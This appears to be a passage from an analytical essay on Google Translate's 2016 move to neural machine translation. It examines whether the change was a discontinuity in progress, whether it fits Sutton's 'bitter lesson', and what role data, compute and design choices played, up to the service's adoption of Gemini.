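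These results depend on the choice of trend. Lewis-Kraus reports that the old system's gains had slowed considerably over the last four years. If 0.3 of its 0.4 rating points came in the first six years and 0.1 in the last four, the neural system's gain would represent 16 years of progress at the recent rate of 0.025 points a year. But AI Impacts does not count catching up after a standstill as a discontinuity. If the slow years are treated as a pause, the total gain since 2012 would be 0.5 points, or ten years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.05 points a year. Four years had passed, so the discontinuity would be six years.

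The numbers are smaller still on the public French test. Baidu's paper came about two years after the 2014 competition, with Luong and colleagues' result in between. If their result came one year after the competition, the earlier rate was 0.5 points a year and Baidu's rise of 2.9 points was a discontinuity of almost five years. If it came only four months after, the earlier rate was 1.5 points a year and the discontinuity nearly disappears. GNMT then added 0.76 points in three months, when the record had been rising by 1.7 points a year, so it was about ten weeks ahead of the trend.

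AI Impacts would probably not count any of these as a robust discontinuity, its term for a clear break from an established trend. It normally requires at least two earlier data points. The French test only just meets that requirement, and Google has not published a series of its internal scores. The figures of eight and ten years depend on one director's account and one journalist's summary.

AI Impacts does not seem to have examined translation itself. It is not among the investigation's 21 case studies or in the group's *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020), which lists about fifty suggestions that the group had investigated partially or not at all.

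AI Impacts has also looked for jumps in image recognition and chess. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling competition in 2012, got 16.4% of images wrong, while every earlier entry had got at least 25% wrong. Many people regard it as the start of the modern boom in neural networks. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. These numbers are also shaky, because there were only two earlier years of data. The chess record is much longer, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The notable exception to the steady trend was a four-year jump in 2008, partly due to new hardware in the tests.

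If Google's internal figures are right, the improvement in translation was bigger than either of these. It would also be unusual among technologies generally. AI Impacts separates measures of a single feature, such as the size of a ship, from measures close to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day. Translation quality is the second kind. AI Impacts studied six trends of that kind and found two discontinuities of more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, neither of them large, even though it had looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps.

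### The dispute over continuity

These calculations are part of a broader disagreement about whether technology, and AI in particular, tends to advance smoothly. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that algorithms mostly improved incrementally, in fairly smooth curves over several years. Katja Grace was later a main author on AI Impacts' investigation, so the two are not fully independent. One reason to expect smooth progress is that when many people work on a problem, somebody usually finds a reasonable method early and others then improve it little by little. Neural translation partly fits this pattern, since several groups worked on it, published their results and overtook each other by a few points.

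A good objection to this argument is that, with enough old papers and hindsight, one can find a gradual trend behind almost any upheaval. A few specialists watched a score rise for two years, but that is little help to everyone else if nobody knew what the score would mean in practice. It may be more useful to ask whether the people who had to respond saw the change coming. By this standard, the switch was sudden for Rekimoto and other users, who had no warning. It was a partial surprise for Hughes, who expected the change but not so soon. Baidu had nearly the same system and can hardly have been surprised.

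According to Lewis-Kraus, Hughes used the phrase "step function forward" at the party after the paper's release, while speaking about the move "from theory into reality". Hughes was describing putting research to use, which is where the jump is easiest to see.

Something similar may have happened with older technologies. AI Impacts, after what it calls a very casual look at the evidence, found that sewing machines improved fairly slowly until they became worth buying, and that the time buyers needed to make clothes then dropped sharply. The Haber process for making ammonia, the basis of artificial fertiliser, used about 60% less energy than a method from eight years earlier. The previous improvement had apparently saved at least 50%, so the Haber process may just have been the one that made ammonia affordable. AI Impacts has since withdrawn its verdict on this case because of a problem with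 the data. If the pattern is real, GNMT is another case in which fairly regular technical improvements crossed a practical threshold and changed what people could use.

Over a longer period, the phrase-based system looks less like a dead end. The University of Edinburgh calls the language model that Google published in 2007 the "unmistakeable forebear" of today's large language models. Progress on the phrase-based system also appeared suddenly. In 2005, the year before Google Translate launched, Franz Och of Google showed in an invited talk that the company had improved its translations just by training the language model on more text. Och had published no new research since joining Google in 2004, so other researchers saw the results all at once.

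## Whether general learning beat engineering

Och's 2005 gains came from giving a simple method more text to learn from. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes more generally from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning.

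Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but not translation. He comes closest to it where he says that statistics and computation gradually took over all of natural language processing after statistical methods won in speech recognition. The phrase-based system was also statistical, so anyone who cites the 2016 switch as a case of the bitter lesson has to treat an earlier winner as the loser. Sutton allows for this, because he describes deep learning as a further step in the same direction that relies "even less on human knowledge".

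### The case for adding translation

Lewis-Kraus describes the old system as code written by hundreds of engineers over ten years, including many rules that corrected word endings and rearranged the output after the phrase lookup. At the party for the GNMT paper, an engineer showed an animation of every change to that code since 2006, and Corrado asked when they could delete the code.

GNMT's single network was also more general than the many pieces it replaced. The strongest evidence is a multilingual experiment in Schuster's slides. Google's engineers trained one network to translate between English and Spanish and between English and Portuguese. Their only change to the design was a marker for the target language at the start of each source sentence. Compared with four separate networks, the shared network scored 0.4 and 0.7 BLEU points higher when translating from English and 0.8 lower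 when translating from either language into English. It could also translate Portuguese into Spanish, scoring 24.0 BLEU, although it had trained on no Portuguese-Spanish sentence pairs. A phrase table can't do this, because it contains only phrase pairs that occurred in its training text.

More famous evidence is the claim that 500 lines of code replaced 500,000. Clark (2017) put it in a headline in *Import AI*, a newsletter about AI research, on 9 October 2017. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly attributes it to Jeff Dean and calls lines of code "a questionable metric". Both accounts are second-hand, and neither explains what Google counted. The 500 lines use TensorFlow, which is itself a large body of software, so the comparison would leave out much of the code the new system needs. The figure may well be right for the code that engineers wrote specifically for translation,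 but it is weak evidence for anything more precise than a large reduction.

The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes a 2018 internal email in which Eric Lehman of Google warned that another company might use deep learning to overtake Google in relevance, apparently that of search results. Lehman cited translation as a precedent. His impression was that deep learning had "reset the translation game" and that "past advantages were sort of wiped out". Google did well after the change, but a small startup still beat its new translator on benchmarks.

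Lehman was describing another team's experience and qualified the account with "my impression," so the email is limited evidence. If it is accurate, ten years of engineering gave Google little advantage once the method changed, as Sutton would expect. The startup's success is harder to reconcile with Sutton's view. The startup presumably had far less computing power than Google, which suggests that skill in designing and training networks still mattered a lot.

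### The old system also learned

An obvious objection to this case is that the phrase-based system had itself beaten methods built on human knowledge by using more data and computation. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) make this point in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, which compares the statistical era with the recent boom in large language models. One of them attended Och's 2005 talk. The largest system presented there had learned from more than a trillion words, using over a thousand processor cores, and researchers realised within about a minute that it had made years of their work irrelevant.

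The same pattern continued in the statistical era. Researchers proposed methods based on grammar or meaning, which often helped when training data was scarce. Google tested the promising ones at full scale, but its production system was still a phrase-based lookup table when Google retired it. In a post for the service's twentieth anniversary, Dean (2026) compares the gains from the larger language model to today's scaling laws, the regular improvements that come with more data and computation.

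The old system already relied partly on machine learning, so the switch was not a contest between learning and hand-written rules, although later accounts imply that it was. Slashdot's *Deep Learning Is Eating Software* quotes the engineer Pete Warden, who lists translation among the cases at Google's parent company in which deep learning replaced "explicit programming logic". That description fits the old system's rules for word endings but not its phrase table or language model, which were learned. High Scalability's *Machine Learning Driven Programming*, based on a talk by Dean, describes the change better. It says that Google replaces a collection of subsystems, some of them already machine-learned, with one more general learned system.

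The reply to the objection is that the old method had stopped scaling well. Saphra and colleagues point out that BLEU rises with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so every further step of the same size requires twice as much:

$$\text{BLEU} \approx a + b \log_2 D$$

Here $D$ is the amount of data, $a$ is a constant and $b$ is the gain from each doubling. If $b$ were half a point, a gain of seven points would take 14 doublings, or about 16,000 times as much data. More text also could not lengthen the language model's memory, which was four words in the 2006 system.

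Saphra and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Koehn and Knowles, say that neural translation also improves logarithmically. But a new method can have a steeper curve. On this reading, GNMT won because it used additional data and computation better than an older learning method did, which still fits the spirit of Sutton's argument.

Hardware helps explain why this happened when it did. The idea of an encoder and a decoder goes back to 1997, and researchers had put a neural language model into a statistical translation system by 2006, but few others took this up for almost a decade. In the meantime, chipmakers could no longer shrink transistors without using more power per unit of area, so they turned to chips that do many calculations in parallel. One such chip, the graphics processor, turned out to suit neural networks. Saphra and colleagues borrow the term "hardware lottery" for cases in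 which the available chips determine which method succeeds. This supports Sutton's emphasis on cheap computation, but the computation also has to be of a kind the method can use.

### The design work that remained

GNMT did not come out of a general method and a large computer without much human help. The experiments of Wu and colleagues show how much some of the design choices mattered in translation from English to French:

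| Design choice | BLEU without it | BLEU with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 wordpieces instead of whole words | 37.90 | 38.95 | 1.05 |
| Length normalisation alone | 30.3 | 31.2 | 0.9 |
| Coverage penalty alone | 30.3 | 31.4 | 1.1 |
| Length normalisation and coverage penalty | 30.3 | 31.4 | 1.1 |
| The same two after extra training for BLEU | 32.0 | 32.2 | 0.2 |

The first row comes from the 2014 competition sentences and the others from development data, which explains the different levels. If the gains from wordpieces and the coverage penalty are additive, they total about 2.1 points. A single GNMT network beat the phrase-based system on the French test by 1.95 points. Without these two design features, the neural network might have had no lead in French, though it would probably have kept one in German, where it was about four points ahead.

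Some of the variation in scores is probably chance. A vocabulary of 16,000 wordpieces scored 37.60, worse than whole words, while one of 8,000 scored 38.27, and there is no obvious reason why the middle size should be the worst. Too strong a correction also did harm, as BLEU fell to 27.2 when length normalisation and the coverage penalty were both at full strength.

Much of the rest of the design came from trial and error. Without residual connections, stacked LSTMs worked well with up to four layers, barely with six, and very poorly beyond eight. Schuster told Lewis-Kraus that it took "hundreds of experiments" to learn that training could stop after a week, and called the decision "a little bit an art". The team was aware of the paradox that a tool for automating more work had needed so much human ingenuity.

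Still, most of this ingenuity was aimed at helping networks learn, and little of it was specific to French or Chinese. Wu and colleagues used the same implementation for many language pairs without adjusting it for any of them. Their wordpiece method was developed for Japanese and Korean speech recognition and uses no knowledge of grammar. Sutton also allows for some design, since he accepts in his essay that modern vision networks have some built-in structure.

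The coverage penalty, which discourages leaving out parts of the source, comes closer to knowledge of translation, but learning made it mostly redundant. After the extra training for BLEU, the combined benefit of this penalty and the other correction fell from 1.1 points to 0.2. Wu and colleagues explain that the network had already learned not to leave things out. Google did not use this training in its production tests, so the penalty stayed.

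Google also made some design choices because it did not yet have enough computing power. A network that worked with single characters, which needs no vocabulary of words or pieces, scored 38.01, less than a point below the best wordpiece model, but took five times as long per sentence. Only the lowest encoder layer processes the sentence in both directions because more such layers would have prevented the GPUs from working in parallel. Sutton expects this kind of engineering to lose its value as computers improve.

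This case gives little support to the search half of Sutton's argument. The decoder normally kept 8 to 12 candidate translations at a time, but reducing this to four or even two barely lowered BLEU. Deeper search had beaten human knowledge in chess, but the translation system's success came almost entirely from learning.

### Computing power and data

Training one basic network for the public English-to-French test took 96 GPUs about six days, equivalent to more than a year and a half on a single GPU. An ensemble needed eight such networks. Extra training to improve the BLEU score took another three days per network. The 2,000 additional GPUs Google gave the team could train about 20 networks at once.

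The public French set had only 36 million sentence pairs, and the network went through them about seven times, judging by the number of training steps. In production, by contrast, a week of training covered around 300 million sentence pairs, only 15% of what Google had for English to French, according to Schuster's slides. That implies a stock of about two billion pairs, most of which Google never used to train the network. Computing power was scarcer than data for this language pair, and cheaper computation would have let Google use more of the data it had.

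Only a few large languages had this advantage, which leads to the most serious objection to the general lesson: the method needs many existing human translations. Unlike a Go program, which can generate its own practice games, GNMT could not generate correct translations to learn from. The examples had to supply the knowledge that engineers no longer wrote into the code. According to Lewis-Kraus, much of Google's training text came from ten years of collected data, including translations that volunteers had contributed. The data from the decade before the switch therefore remained valuable even though Google retired the code.

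It is unclear from GNMT's results how strongly the neural advantage depended on the amount of data. GNMT's lead over the phrase-based system was about twice as large in German as in French, although the German training set was only about a seventh of the size. Wu and colleagues did have to train smaller networks for fewer steps on the German set, and to guard more strongly against overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning from them. Two languages are too few to separate the effect of data from that of grammar, and the German set's 5 million sentence pairs are still a lot by the standards of most languages.

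For languages with few translated examples, people have had to collect them. Saphra and colleagues list translated Bibles, the parliamentary record of Nunavut in northern Canada, and Haitian Creole texts that researchers quickly assembled after the 2010 earthquake. A defender of the bitter lesson can correctly reply that collecting examples is not the same as telling a computer how to translate, and that the same learning method then works on all of them. But the lesson is still narrower, because general learning replaced much of the engineering where examples were plentiful and did much less where they were scarce.

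### What replaced GNMT

GNMT's design soon began to look over-engineered. In December 2017, about a year after the main launch, Schuster's slides listed networks built on attention alone among the next steps from research and called them "even simpler". People designed this network, the Transformer, too, but they did so by removing the recurrent LSTM layers that had taken the GNMT team so much effort to stack. The Transformer displaced recurrent networks in translation research and became the basis of large language models.

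Large language models are a further test of general learning because they are trained mainly on ordinary text and for many purposes, while GNMT was trained only to translate. According to Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, the service began with statistical learning in 2006, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now uses Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Google first brought Gemini to the service's text translation in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 other languages. Google gives the example of the idiom "stealing my thunder", which Gemini interprets from context and a literal translation gets wrong.

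The replacement was not complete in 2026. Ishii's *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (2026) reports that in mid-September the Android app in Japan let users choose between an "advanced" Gemini model and a "classic" one, while the web and iPhone versions did not yet seem to have this option. On 2 December Google began using Gemini 4 Live Translate for live speech. In Google's tests the translated audio started after 1.83 seconds, compared with 3.20 for the previous model, according to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026). But the translation of each word arrived later on average than before.

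In one way the move to Gemini fits Sutton's argument better than the 2016 switch, since a general model is replacing systems Google built specifically for translation. The move also reduces the dependence on paired sentences. Lehman anticipated this in 2018, taking the language model BERT as a sign that learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback. The improvement in quality is harder to judge, because Dean calls all three changes major leaps but gives no translation scores for any of them.

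Machine translation still needs data. Saphra and colleagues note that the training text of large language models is overwhelmingly English, and that machine translation remains impossible for most of the world's estimated 7,000 languages. Google Translate now covers almost 250, which Yao says is enough for 95% of the world's population.
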